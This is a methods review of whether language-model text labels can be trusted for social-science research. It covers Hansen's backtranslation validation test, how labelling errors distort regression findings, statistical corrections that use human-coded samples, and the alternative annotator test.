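How similar the texts should be depends on their subject and style, so Hansen simulates a threshold. The model writes a text from the label to stand in for the original, and Hansen calculates its average similarity to other texts written from the same label. Repeating this many times gives the range of scores to expect if the label is right. The label fails if the original text's score is in the lowest 5% of that range. Hansen therefore starts by assuming that the label is valid, and it passes if the test can't refute it.

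The prerequisites are meant to stop a bad text generator from distorting the result:

- Annotation backtranslation requires the model to write a text from a label and then give that text the same label again, at least 90% of the time.
- Separation requires different labels to produce distinguishable texts. Otherwise a model that wrote much the same text for every label could validate anything.

If either prerequisite fails, the label counts as neither valid nor invalid.

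Hansen's first example is a passage from a bank's annual report, which warns that a fall in oil prices or commercial property values could hurt the bank's clients. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model when she ran the experiments, labelled the passage negative. She then asked the same model to write negative passages for a bank's annual report. Her prompt also gave the topic (how market conditions affect clients), the length (about 90 words) and the style (passive voice), so the model had much more information than the label alone.

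The model wrote 100 such passages and again labelled all of them negative. Their average similarity was 0.577 to positive passages and 0.596 to neutral ones, both low enough to pass the separation test. The original passage scored 0.623 against a threshold of about 0.62, so the label passed by no more than 0.003.

### Which labels passed

Hansen ran the test on five passages: the bank report, an earnings call, a news article, a central banker's speech and a Reddit comment. Labels for sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) passed on all five. Labels for temporal focus (past, present or future) passed on four, as did labels for a topic the passage really discussed.

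The results were worse for finer or vaguer categories. Sentiment on a five-point scale passed on three passages and failed on two, both labeled "mostly negative". When the model labeled its own "mostly negative" texts, it chose that label only 5% to 7% of the time. Clarity, with the labels "clear" and "vague", passed on two passages, even though Hansen had defined both terms in the prompts.

Some failures are reassuring because the test flagged a wrong label and two texts with no single obvious answer, all without human coding. The model labeled the bank passage as discussing investments, a topic Hansen had chosen because it was absent, and the label scored 0.545, below the threshold of 0.590. The Reddit comment, which failed on temporal focus, contains a remark about the past, one about the present and a prediction. A longer Reddit thread full of sarcasm failed on sentiment.

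Other labels failed the test but seem correct. For example, the technology label failed even though the earnings call clearly discusses technology. Hansen calls the test conservative and explains that it can reject a correct label when the writing prompt leaves out too much about the original. This may have happened in her clarity experiment. The printed prompt for the bank passage specifies texts about the bank's business model, technology and quarterly performance, but the passage is about something else. If she used that prompt, the low score of 0.550 may reflect the wrong topic and be weak evidence about clarity.

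The result also depends on which model is used. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude 3 Haiku and a small Llama model all labelled the news article "mostly negative", but the label passed with the two weaker models and failed with Sonnet, the strongest. Hansen accepts this dependence because she treats the model and its prompt as one instrument and validates them together. But a researcher can't learn from these results whether the article is mostly negative.

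### The separation test passes almost everything

The separation prerequisite has a more serious problem, because its threshold comes from the same two labels being tested. Hansen averages the similarity between texts written from two different labels. She then has the model write new texts from the same two labels and computes the same average, repeating this many times. Separation fails only if the first average is higher than 95% of the later ones.

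But all these averages come from the same procedure. The first should pass about 95% of the time however alike the two sets of texts are, and a model that ignored the label completely would pass just as often. The effect is visible in her results for the bank passage on the five-point scale, where the assigned label was "negative":

| Other label | Similarity to "negative" texts | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
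| Positive | 0.566 | 0.590 |
| Mostly positive | 0.568 | 0.596 |
| Neutral | 0.604 | 0.640 |
| Mostly negative | 0.639 | 0.675 |

The threshold rises with the similarity it is supposed to limit. All 55 separation tests she reports for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the five passages were passes. The comparison of "mostly negative" with "negative" for the news article passed even though the model almost never recognised its own "mostly negative" texts as mostly negative.

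In her figures, the average similarity between neutral and positive texts is also the score a typical neutral text would get if the model wrongly labelled it positive. For the earnings call, that score is 0.626, above the 0.609 threshold for a valid "positive" label, so a typical neutral text with the wrong label would pass with the same score as the real passage. Three of the ten wrong labels in the simple sentiment experiment would pass in this way, and three of ten would also pass in the temporal focus experiment. The result is better for the bank passage, because typical positive and neutral texts would both fall below its threshold.

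Hansen acknowledges that a crude embedding model might treat "aggressive depreciation strategy" as bad news because the words sound negative, even though the sentence describes a successful way to cut taxes. She expects such a model to fail the separation test. But the same embedding model produces both the score and the threshold, so the error would raise both and the test might not catch it.

Hansen compares the original only with texts written from the assigned label. A simple, helpful control would be to have the model write texts from every available label, then check whether the assigned label produces the closest match to the original.

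### The comparison with human labels

For a larger trial, Hansen used the Financial Phrasebank, a collection of about 5,000 sentences from financial news. Between five and eight people, mostly master's students in business subjects, labelled each sentence by its likely effect on a share price. She drew 100 sentences on which all its labellers agreed and 100 on which only 50% to 66% agreed, then dropped any that failed a prerequisite.

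| | Coders all agreed | Coders split |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences tested | 84 | 82 |
| Model's label passed the test | 69 (82%) | 56 (68%) |
| Model's label matched the human label | 77 (92%) | 53 (65%) |
| Label did not match | 7 | 29 |
| Label did not match but passed | 5 | 16 |

Hansen calls both percentages accuracy and concludes that the test can serve as a practical alternative to human labels. The percentages differ by less than four points, but the two methods disagreed on 29 of the 82 sentences where the coders were split. In 13 of these, the model's label matched the human label but failed the test, and in the other 16 it passed the test but did not match the human label.

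The test helped a little as a filter. Across both sets, 80% of the labels that matched the human ones passed, compared with 58% of those that didn't. Keeping only the labels that passed would have reduced the share of mismatches from 22% to 17%, or from 8% to 7% where all the coders had agreed. Part of this gain reflects which label the model chose, because its neutral labels always matched the human ones and nearly always passed. Among its positive labels, 62% of the matches and 52% of the mismatches passed, a gap that could easily be due to chance with 81 sentences.

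Hansen interprets the mismatches in the model's favour. In all 36, people had chosen neutral and the model had chosen positive (31 times) or negative (5 times). She suspects that people use neutral when they are unsure. One of her examples reports restructuring costs of about 30 million euros. All the coders called it neutral and the model called it negative, and an investor might well agree with the model. Another says a share price did 0.6% worse than the market that day. The model called this negative too, but the instructions asked how the news would influence the price, and the sentence describes a price change that had already happened. Neutral is therefore a defensible answer, and the sentence may have more than one reasonable label.

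The one-sided pattern could also arise because the model has a lower threshold than the coders for deciding that news will move a share price. If so, it would also write mildly upbeat business news when asked for a positive sentence, and its texts would resemble the sentences it had labelled too generously. The writing prompt makes a resemblance even more likely, because in this trial Hansen included the original sentence and asked for others like it in style and topic. She relied on the separation test to keep the texts from depending too heavily on that sentence.

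### One model doing both jobs

Hansen recognizes that having a model check itself could be called circular, and she considers how the labelling and the writing could fail together. If the model labels a positive text negative and then writes properly negative texts, they won't resemble the original. If it writes positive texts whatever the label, the separation test should reveal the problem. Her tests would miss a model that called positive texts negative and negative texts positive, then made the same swap when writing. The rebuilt texts would resemble the originals even though every label was wrong. She considers this highly unlikely because the two sets of errors would have to cancel exactly.

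In Hansen's experiments, one model did both the labelling and the writing. If it misunderstands a category, it can apply the same misunderstanding in both steps, and the errors then cancel without the strange coincidence this would take with separate systems. Backtranslation can't expose the misunderstanding because it only requires the two steps to be consistent with each other. The misunderstanding can carry over because, as Hansen herself says in defending the requirement that a labeller also be able to write, a language model uses the same network and learned representations for both tasks.

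A current model may draw the boundary of a category in the wrong place, though it is unlikely to confuse positive with negative. Suppose a researcher defines moral rhetoric as language that judges conduct to be right or wrong, but the model counts any vivid account of harm. It then gives the label to a report of deaths in a flood that judges no one's conduct. When asked to write moral rhetoric about floods, the model describes more suffering, labels those texts as moral rhetoric too, and finds that they resemble the report, so the wrong label passes the test.

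This could happen even when the prompt contains the right definition. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) moved the definitions in three political codebooks to different labels, so that a model could follow either the written definition or the label's usual meaning. On news reports of protests, Mistral-7B followed the usual meaning in 56% of cases and the new definition in 11%. For the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, tested on fewer texts, the figures were 57% and 24.5%. Both are open-weight models weaker than the one Hansen used, which may follow definitions better.

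An earlier study, *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (2025), concluded that models rely heavily on the definitions they receive, because performance dropped when the researchers swapped or corrupted those definitions. This is compatible with the findings of Mishra and colleagues, in whose tests many answers fitted neither the old meaning nor the new, because swapped definitions can disrupt a model's labels without making it apply the new ones.

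Definitions influence a model's labels, but they don't remove the problem. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, tested nine models on toxicity labels. Adding definitions or examples to the prompt corrected only 34.8% of the errors the models made without them. When given a definition from a different dataset, the models changed how often they used the label, but their average stated confidence stayed between 85% and 91%. So a label could pass the test even if the model used its own definition for both labeling and rebuilding the text, or followed a bad definition that the researcher wrote into both prompts.

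Backtranslation can still detect when a model applies a concept inconsistently. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) had models write an example of a concept and then judge whether the example fit the concept. Every model sometimes rejected its own examples, with incoherence scores from 0.02 to 0.64. The study distinguishes this incoherence from a consistent but slightly wrong understanding of a concept, which backtranslation does not detect.

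In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) examined whether models that are consistent in this way are also more often correct. They ran ten models through twelve tests in which a model produces something and then judges it, and compared the results with how often each model repeated medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. The more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for medical knowledge. Within a single model, greater consistency on a concept predicted neither more nor fewer mistakes. The study covers only medicine and ten models, and the association depended considerably on one of the twelve tests. The results don't support choosing a model because it is consistent, though they also don't show that consistency causes errors.

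Hansen's framework allows a different model to do the writing. That would make a shared misunderstanding less likely, though two models may still have the same one. It might also help with another limit she acknowledges, which is that a model may recognise hate speech but refuse to write it, so the test can't validate a correct label. Researchers who study abuse or extremism would often face this problem.

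Hansen tested only the labels the model had chosen, so we still don't know how often the test accepts wrong labels. Nobody appears to have published a replication of the test or a reply to it. A useful replication would start from texts whose labels are not in dispute, assign wrong labels on purpose and count how many pass.

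## The view that a human-coded sample is indispensable

Researchers usually collect interpretive labels to answer a further question, such as whether one party's speeches contain more moral rhetoric than another's or whether a reading programme improved children's essays. People who insist on a human-coded sample therefore judge a model's labels by how they affect the answer. Some labelling errors barely change it, while others reverse it. On this view, a researcher can't tell which kind of error a dataset contains without labels from outside the model.

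Many researchers do without human-coded samples. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) reviewed 93 papers on using LLMs to label social science data. Of these, 85 recommended the practice at least under some conditions, and 48 of those 85 ignored validation.

### How labelling errors distort a finding

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan work through the problem for linear regression in *Large Language Models*. Suppose a researcher wants to know how the topic of a bill in Congress depends on its sponsor's party. If correct labels would give the coefficient β\*, a model's labels give

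β = β\* + λ

Here λ is the coefficient from regressing the model's errors (its label minus the correct one) on the sponsor's party. If the model overcounts health bills by the same amount for both parties, λ is zero and the comparison between the parties is still right, even though the total is too high. If it overcounts them more for one party, λ isn't zero and the comparison is wrong.

Accuracy doesn't settle the matter, because it counts errors without showing where they fall. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated 10,000 patient records in which a drug made a side effect more likely, with a true coefficient of 1.0. Three artificial labellers then decided which records mentioned the side effect:

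| Labeller's errors | Accuracy | Estimated coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Mostly missed side effects in treated patients | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Mostly missed side effects in untreated patients | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The two more accurate labellers produced worse estimates than the one that made random mistakes. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports a related result for rating scales and continuous scores, where uncorrected model scores produced the most false positives when the model agreed closely with people. This is probably because a precise labeller has little random noise to hide a small bias.

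Running several models or prompts can show that something is wrong. Ludwig and colleagues had five OpenAI models, including GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, label financial headlines as good or bad news under nine different prompts. They estimated how the labels related to later stock returns. The size of the relationship, and sometimes its direction, changed with the model and the prompt. But this spread doesn't show which estimate is right, and a narrow spread would not rule out an error that every version shared.

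### Errors that depend on who is speaking

In the best-known real example, the errors depended on who was speaking. *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2025) draws on 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their hosts in Bangladesh about their hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists had coded 789 of the interviews, using codes that required fine distinctions, such as between an ambition (a concrete goal, like becoming a doctor) and an aspiration (a value, like living with dignity).

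In Ashwin and colleagues' 2023 preprint, three models received a definition and four worked examples for each code, and had to explain each label before giving it. ChatGPT did best, with an average F1 of 0.41 over 19 codes, but a much simpler model trained on the sociologists' codes reached 0.54. ChatGPT also exaggerated the gap between secular and religious aspirations. Secular aspirations were about three times as common as religious ones in its codes, compared with about 1.2 times in the human codes.

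The researchers then tested whether each model's errors varied with the interviewee's characteristics, such as refugee status, education and the sex of the eldest child. According to *Correct codes for the wrong reasons*, which summarises the published version, the best LLM's errors varied in this way for ten of the 19 codes, compared with one for the trained model.

ChatGPT's coding errors changed the findings. In the sociologists' codes, refugees expressed low educational ambitions for their children significantly more often than hosts did, but in ChatGPT's codes the difference had the opposite sign and was not significant. In ChatGPT's codes, parents of sons also expressed low ambitions significantly more often than parents of daughters, while the human codes gave no evidence of this. A researcher who had only ChatGPT's labels could have published a finding about boys that came entirely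 from its errors.

The comparison somewhat favours the trained model, because it learned from the same sociologists whose codes served as the standard. It would have reproduced any slant in their coding, while an LLM without that slant would have looked biased. The interviews were also machine-translated into English, and the models in the preprint date from 2023.

However, newer evidence suggests that labels depend on the speaker. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) put names associated with different ethnic groups into 211 short biographies and had 19 models answer 39 yes-or-no questions about them. The names shifted the labels for character and competence in line with stereotypes, but judgements of whether to hire the person favoured minority names.

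This experiment needed no human labels, because the biographies were otherwise similar and the names should have made no difference. So a researcher can find some biases by comparing a model's labels with each other. But the method only works for features that the researcher thinks to test and can swap without changing the meaning. It also doesn't show how much the bias would shift an estimate based on real texts.

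### How often the conclusion changes

To find out how common such reversals are, Baumann and colleagues repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published datasets, including political ideology, stance, politeness and humour. They used 18 models, from very small ones to GPT-4o, with five to seven prompts per task, and collected 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label was more common in one group of texts than in another. About half the groupings came from the original data, such as the author's sex, and the rest were based on whether a text contained a certain keyword.

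The researchers ran each test twice on the same texts, once with human labels and once with a model's. They counted the model's result as wrong if it differed from the human one in statistical significance or in direction. A model that matched the human labels exactly would therefore never have been counted as wrong.

GPT-4o's labels showed a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show one, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time, for a combined error rate of 36%. The headline figure of 31% is the average of the 26% and 36% error rates. For the smallest models it was 50%, hardly better than the 53% random labels would have produced. Even when GPT-4o's labels gave a significant result in the right direction, the effect size was off by 41% on average.

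The 31% gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real effect, so it doesn't estimate how many published findings are wrong. It also includes small errors, such as a *p*-value that moves from 0.04 to 0.06. False positives were most common where the human result was already close to the threshold, but errors were also frequent far from it. High agreement with the human labels didn't prevent errors either. On one task, deciding whether tweets were relevant to a topic, a model and prompt with an F1 of 0.96 still led to wrong conclusions 16% of the time.

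Baumann and colleagues also found no significant link between the risk of a wrong conclusion and how well human coders agreed on the task. They conclude that high human agreement is no reason to skip validation. Their evidence is limited because they had removed the texts on which coders disagreed. All but five of the tasks with a reported alpha then had an alpha of exactly 1, which left little variation in agreement to test. *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation* (2026) did find a link, using a different measure. Seven models labelled 121 features of rituals in 567 excerpts, and they did worst on the features that human coders also found hard to agree on. Human agreement may therefore help predict a model's accuracy without predicting whether its errors will distort a particular comparison.

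Removing the disputed texts also makes it hard to dismiss the models' errors as alternative readings, since most of the errors were on texts that the coders found clear.

#### Newer models

Baumann and colleagues found that more capable models led to fewer wrong conclusions. The models they tested are now old, so the best current models may lead to wrong conclusions less than 31% of the time. Yang and Wang partly update the evidence by reanalysing two published studies with eight models, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models and Google's Gemma 3.

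One study was a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 young pupils in the United States. With essay scores from human raters, the programme's estimated effect was 0.44. The eight estimates based on models' scores were all positive and significant, but ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. The model whose scores correlated best with the human ones, gpt-oss-120B, did not give the estimate closest to 0.44. Averaging the models would not have recovered the human result, because all eight estimates were below it.

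The other study tested whether Russian state television credits officials with good economic news more often than it blames them for bad news. Human labels showed that it does, and labels from the gpt-oss models gave the same result. Labels from Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B gave the opposite result. Gemma and gpt-oss-120B labeled half of the news items differently.

These two studies were chosen to illustrate a problem, so they don't give a new error rate. Neither they nor the tests by Ludwig and colleagues include the leading models of late 2026. Nineteen current models failed to recognise empathy as human coders had labelled it, which suggests that the problem persists on at least some tasks. A large test like Baumann and colleagues', run on the newest models, would be much better evidence.

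### Correcting an estimate with a random sample

A human-coded sample can reveal a model's errors and also let the researcher correct the model's estimates for them. Suppose a model finds moral rhetoric in 30% of 10,000 speeches. People code a random 200 of them and find it in 22%, while the model found it in 31% of the same 200. The model overcounted by 9 percentage points in the sample, so the corrected estimate for all the speeches is 30 − 9, or 21%.

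The precision depends on how often the labels differ. Suppose the model marked 24 of the 200 speeches (12%) that people did not, and people marked 6 (3%) that the model did not. The difference between the two labels then has a variance of 0.12 + 0.03 − 0.09², or 0.142. The standard error, which measures how much an estimate typically varies from sample to sample, is √(0.142 / 200), or about 2.7 percentage points. The human labels alone would give 22% with a standard error of 2.9 points. Adding the model's labels therefore improves precision about as much as adding 40 human labels would.

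The uncorrected estimate of 30% looks far more precise, with a standard error below 0.5 percentage points. Its 95% confidence interval would run from about 29% to 31%, well above the corrected estimate. More speeches would narrow the interval but not move it closer to the true value.

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, generalises this calculation. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version with an adjustable weight, *w*, on the model's labels:

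estimate = w × (model's rate in the full set) + (human rate in the sample − w × model's rate in the sample)

The example above uses a weight of 1. A weight of 0 would use only the human labels. For any weight fixed in advance, the estimate is right on average even if the model is badly biased, and a good choice of weight makes it at least as precise as the human labels alone. In the example, the best weight is about 0.57, which gives an estimate of 21.4% and cuts the standard error to 2.3 points. That is the precision that about 330 human labels would give without the model, instead of the 200 used here.

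*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* estimates a slightly smaller benefit. If the squared correlation between the model's labels and the human labels is 0.4, as in this example, each human label is worth about one and a half labels. The study recommends a correlation at least that high.

#### Correcting a regression

Ludwig and colleagues apply the same idea to regression when the label is the outcome. The researcher runs the regression with the model's labels, runs it again with the model's errors in the human-coded sample as the outcome, and subtracts the second coefficient from the first. This removes λ, the part of the result that comes from errors.

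Design-based supervised learning, introduced by Egami and colleagues in 2023, corrects each text's label before the regression. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, give the formula:

corrected label = g + (R / π) × (human label − g)

Here *g* is a prediction of the human label from the model's output and other known features, *R* is 1 if people coded the text and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability that the text was chosen for coding. Uncoded texts keep their predictions, while each coded text gets a correction that also represents similar texts outside the sample.

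With 200 of 10,000 speeches coded, π is 0.02, so each correction counts 50 times. If the researcher uses the model's label as *g*, a speech that the model marked yes and people marked no gets a corrected label of 1 − 50, or −49. That value makes no sense for a single speech, but the average over all 10,000 is again 21%. Small samples can give unstable results because a few texts on which the model and people disagree have a large influence.

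Both methods need a random sample with known selection probabilities. Human review of only the texts that a model labeled with low confidence doesn't meet this condition, because it leaves errors among the confident labels unmeasured. A researcher can still code low-confidence texts more often, as long as every text has some chance of selection and the calculation accounts for the different chances. One such method, confidence-driven inference, uses the model's stated confidence to decide where human coding will help most.

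The model's evidence about itself is therefore useful even to people who don't accept it as validation. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) similarly finds that keeping the model's probabilities for every possible label, instead of only its top choice, can affect the precision of the corrected result. Poor confidence scores reduce precision, but the human labels still remove the bias.

Ludwig and colleagues tested their correction on 10,000 congressional bills that trained annotators had labelled by policy topic. In each simulation, they drew 5,000 bills and revealed the human labels for only 250. They repeated this 1,000 times for many combinations of topic, model and prompt. The uncorrected estimates were often substantially biased. The corrected ones were right on average, and their 95% confidence intervals contained the target about 95% of the time. Correction also removes much of the temptation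 to try prompts until one gives the desired result, because every prompt then estimates the same quantity.

### How many human labels are needed

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests that experts code 5% to 10% of the texts. That is 500 to 1,000 speeches in the example, but 50,000 to 100,000 in a collection of a million. In a large collection, precision depends on the number of human labels and hardly at all on their share of the total. With the error rates from the example, the standard errors in percentage points would be:

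| Human labels | Human labels alone | Corrected, weight of 1 | Corrected, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| 200 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 500 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many labels. Even at the best weight, a researcher needs roughly 1,000 human labels to estimate the rate to within about 2 points.

Studies differ on how many human-coded documents are needed. Ludwig and colleagues got similar results with only 125 coded bills. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) tested prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning on four datasets and found that the corrections became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels. Rare categories require larger samples. If only 2% of speeches contain moral rhetoric, a random sample of 200 will include about four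 that do, too few to estimate how often the model misses it.

### The cost in missed effects

Comparing groups takes more labels than estimating one overall rate. Suppose the 10,000 speeches are split evenly between two parties whose true rates of moral rhetoric differ by 10 points. With 100 human-coded speeches per party and a weight of 1, the corrected difference has a standard error of about 5.3 points. A standard significance test would miss the difference slightly more than half the time.

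The uncorrected labels would almost certainly reveal this difference if the model's error rates were the same for both parties. But if the parties didn't differ and the model overcounted by 3 points more for one of them, the test would still show a significant difference about nine times in ten.

Baumann and colleagues found the same trade-off. When they used the model's labels without correction, or just replaced some with human ones, they got false positives in 30% to 38% of the cases without a real effect. With only 100 human labels and no model, the rate was about 10%. Confidence-driven inference, also with 100 human labels, reduced it to the intended 5%. But the corrected methods missed real effects up to 60 percentage points more often than the uncorrected mixture of human and model labels. A corrected result that isn't significant is therefore weak evidence that there is no effect,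 unless the human sample is large.

Using 1,000 human labels without any model worked best overall in their test, reducing the rate of wrong conclusions to about 20%. They recommend human labels alone or confidence-driven inference when a false discovery would be worse than a missed effect, and the uncorrected mixture when a missed effect would be worse.

Ludwig and colleagues, by contrast, found the model's labels worth using. In their simulations, corrected estimates were consistently more accurate than estimates from the human labels alone. The results may differ partly because they measured how far an estimate was from its target, while Baumann and colleagues counted changes in significance. The tasks also differed. A bill's topic is usually plain from its description, so the models' labels were probably more informative than they are for ideology or framing. For harder interpretive labels,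 a researcher shouldn't assume the model will add much, but can check how well its labels correlate with the human labels in a pilot sample.

### Correction without human labels

Some statisticians argue that researchers could do without human labels. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) proposes a correction that uses several imperfect labels for each text. In the simplest version of this old idea, three labellers are each right more often than not and make their mistakes independently. Researchers can then work out how often each labeller is wrong from how often each pair agrees.

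The models' mistakes must be independent. If two models make the same mistakes, they agree more often, and the calculation overestimates their accuracy. The study relaxes this requirement by accounting for features of the text, such as its length, style and language, so that mistakes only have to be independent among texts with the same features.

Ludwig and colleagues doubt that this kind of assumption holds for LLMs. One model's labels under different prompts are surely correlated, and different models learned from much of the same text. The calculation also can't include features that researchers don't know about. A small human-coded sample could test the assumption, but a researcher who has one can use it directly for the correction.

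### When the human labels are wrong

The most serious objection to correction is that it assumes the human codings are correct. In the example, the estimate fell from 30% to 21% because people marked fewer speeches than the model did. If they overlooked moral rhetoric that the model recognised, the correction made the estimate less accurate.

Chew and Williams simulated 50,000 texts, some of them harder than others for both the model and the human coders, with a true regression coefficient of 1. Estimates were too low by 0.41 to 0.85 whether they used the model's raw labels, a single coder's labels, or standard design-based supervised learning with the majority label of two coders. None of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value. A majority vote didn't help because both coders tended to make mistakes on the same hard texts.

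Their remedy adds another layer of human judgement. Two coders label a random sample of the texts, and an expert adjudicator decides the labels for a random part of that sample. The method uses the adjudicated labels to correct the coders' labels, and then the corrected labels to correct the model's. The adjudicator must also review some texts on which the coders agreed, because otherwise the coders' shared mistakes would go undetected.

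Chew and Williams tested the two-layer correction on about 116,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, to see whether logged-in editors made fewer personal attacks. Methods that took the coders' labels as correct were off by about 0.33 on a coefficient of −1.42, while the correction was off by less than 0.01. The correction was also somewhat more precise than using the adjudicated labels alone. But it needed about 11,600 comments coded by two people, 2,900 of them adjudicated, and the "truth" used for comparison was itself an estimate from a separate panel of crowdworkers.

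The objection then applies to the adjudicator. Chew and Williams acknowledge that their method inherits any bias in the adjudicated labels. They define the target as the label that the adjudication procedure would assign, and don't claim that this label is objectively correct.

Ludwig and colleagues take a similar position. They define the correct label as the one the researcher would get from the best available procedure if time and money were no constraint, which usually means careful reading by the researcher or an expert. Correction then estimates what the study would have found if these people had read every text. This claim is modest but useful, because the researcher can say whose reading the result represents and others can dispute it. It doesn't require people to read better than the model, which matters because human coders who agree can still be wrong.

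The argument is weakest where a text has more than one defensible reading. Baumann and colleagues had removed disputed texts, so their error rates don't apply to such cases. A single corrected figure would also hide the choice between readings, which a range of estimates could show. Ludwig and colleagues recognise that some concepts may have no correct label, even in principle. A researcher could then define the concept as whatever a particular model returns for a particular prompt, which would make the labels correct by definition. They object that this replaces the concept people care about with a fact about one product, and ask whether published work would need revisiting with every new model. They would prefer researchers to compare the model's labels with experts' labels and study the differences to work out what the concept means.

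## The view that human coders are fellow annotators and not the standard

Correcting a model's estimates with human labels assumes that those labels are right, which some researchers no longer take for granted. *AI and Research Methods*, a survey of how political scientists use language models, argues that human-coded standards become less secure as models match or exceed people on some tasks. Nakamura and colleagues treat a person and a model as two annotators applying the same codebook, and don't assume that the person is right when the labels differ.

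Researchers who take this view still need human labels. They have several people code the same texts, then check whether the model agrees with those coders as much as another person would.

### Comparing a model with a panel of coders

Most studies reduce the human coders' labels to a consensus label and count how often the model matches it. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) object that nobody has established what score is good enough. An F1 of 0.6 might be poor on an easy task but excellent on one where people rarely agree.

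Scoring each person against the same consensus doesn't solve this, because each person helped create it. Suppose three coders label texts yes or no by tossing coins. Each coder matches the majority 75% of the time, since a coder is outvoted only when both others give the opposite answer. A model that also tosses a coin matches the majority only 50% of the time, so it appears to be 25 points behind the people even though it is no worse than they are.

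Leaving out one coder at a time removes this advantage. The researcher sets coder A aside and compares both A and the model with coders B and C. Then B and C each take a turn as the excluded coder.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues turn this comparison into a statistical test. It needs at least three coders, and they suggest that 50 to 100 texts are usually enough. The steps are:

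1. Set one coder aside. For each text, find the share of the remaining coders who gave the same label as the model, and the share who gave the same label as the excluded coder.
2. Whoever has the larger share wins the text. If the shares are equal, both get credit.
3. Calculate the share of texts on which the model wins or ties, ρ_model, and the share on which the excluded coder wins or ties, ρ_coder.
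4. Test whether ρ_model is significantly greater than ρ_coder − ε. The margin ε allows for the fact that the model is cheaper.
5. Repeat this for every coder, with an adjustment for running several tests. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

For example, suppose three students code 100 speeches for moral rhetoric. With coder A set aside, the model wins 14 speeches, A wins 16, and they tie on 70. The model's rate is then 84% and A's is 86%. Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.15 for skilled annotators such as students, so the test only has to show that the model is less than 15 points behind A. The model passes, with a *p*-value of about 0.01. With a margin of 0.1, the *p*-value is about 0.07 and the model fails. A pass therefore means that the model is unlikely to be much worse than another coder, not that it is equally good.

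The margin has a large effect on the results. In their experiments, almost every model passed on almost every dataset when the margin was above 0.3, and almost every model failed when it was below 0.05. They recommend 0.1 for crowd workers and 0.2 for experts, because expert labels cost more. This allows the model to fall further behind when the human labels are better. They accept other values if the researcher justifies them, so it would be sensible to fix the margin before seeing any results.

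They tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on nine of them with some form of prompt. GPT-4o succeeded against all four coders on yes-or-no questions about how news articles frame climate change. Results also varied within a dataset. In one, experts judged ten aspects of the emotional support that chatbots gave to queer young people. Every model passed on sensitivity and failed on four other aspects. The difficult aspects often required more emotional intelligence or understanding of context. A researcher would therefore need to run the test separately for each label.

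#### When a poor labeller passes

A model can pass the test because the people it is compared with agree little with each other. In one dataset, eight crowd workers sorted the relationship between two associated words into 16 categories. GPT-4o matched their majority label only 38% of the time, but it passed because two workers matched each other only 33% of the time. The result supports replacing one of these workers with GPT-4o, although the workers' labels and GPT-4o's may all be too poor to use. Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report how well the people agreed and to use a small margin if agreement is low.

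Rare labels cause a more serious problem. Suppose three coders look for moral rhetoric in 100 texts. All three find it in the same five texts, and each also finds it in five texts where the other two don't. Each pair then has a kappa of 0.44, the same as the two coders in the first kappa example. Suppose also that a model answers no to every text. Compared with coder A, it agrees with the other two coders less on the five texts that all three marked, more on the five that only A marked, and equally on the other 90. Both rates are therefore 95%. Even though the model never finds moral rhetoric, it easily passes against all three coders with a margin of 0.1.

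In Calderon and colleagues' data, people rating summaries for consistency gave the top score 89% of the time. Mistral 7B passed their test on this aspect with similarly lopsided scores, although its ratings across the whole dataset had a correlation of only 0.12 with the human ones. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test that reweights the texts when labels are uneven, which researchers would need for many interpretive labels.

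They also prove that a model that always gives the majority label wins or ties on every text. An excluded coder who voted with the majority gets the same score as the model, and one who voted against the majority matches fewer of the other coders. So the test treats each coder as replaceable but still uses the group as the standard. If the whole panel misreads a text and the model reads it correctly, the model loses to every coder on that text.

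### Letting coders mark several labels

These comparisons usually rely on a single label from each coder, even when the coder considers several reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues, who proposed having raters mark every reasonable option, show how much the forced choice can hide. They use β for the probability that a rater who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. Suppose 40% of raters call a comment toxic and β is 0.3. Of the 60% who chose "not toxic", 30% would also have accepted "toxic", so the share who consider "toxic" reasonable is

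0.40 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.58

If a website removes comments that at least half of raters could reasonably call toxic, it would keep this comment based on the forced choices but remove it based on the fuller ratings.

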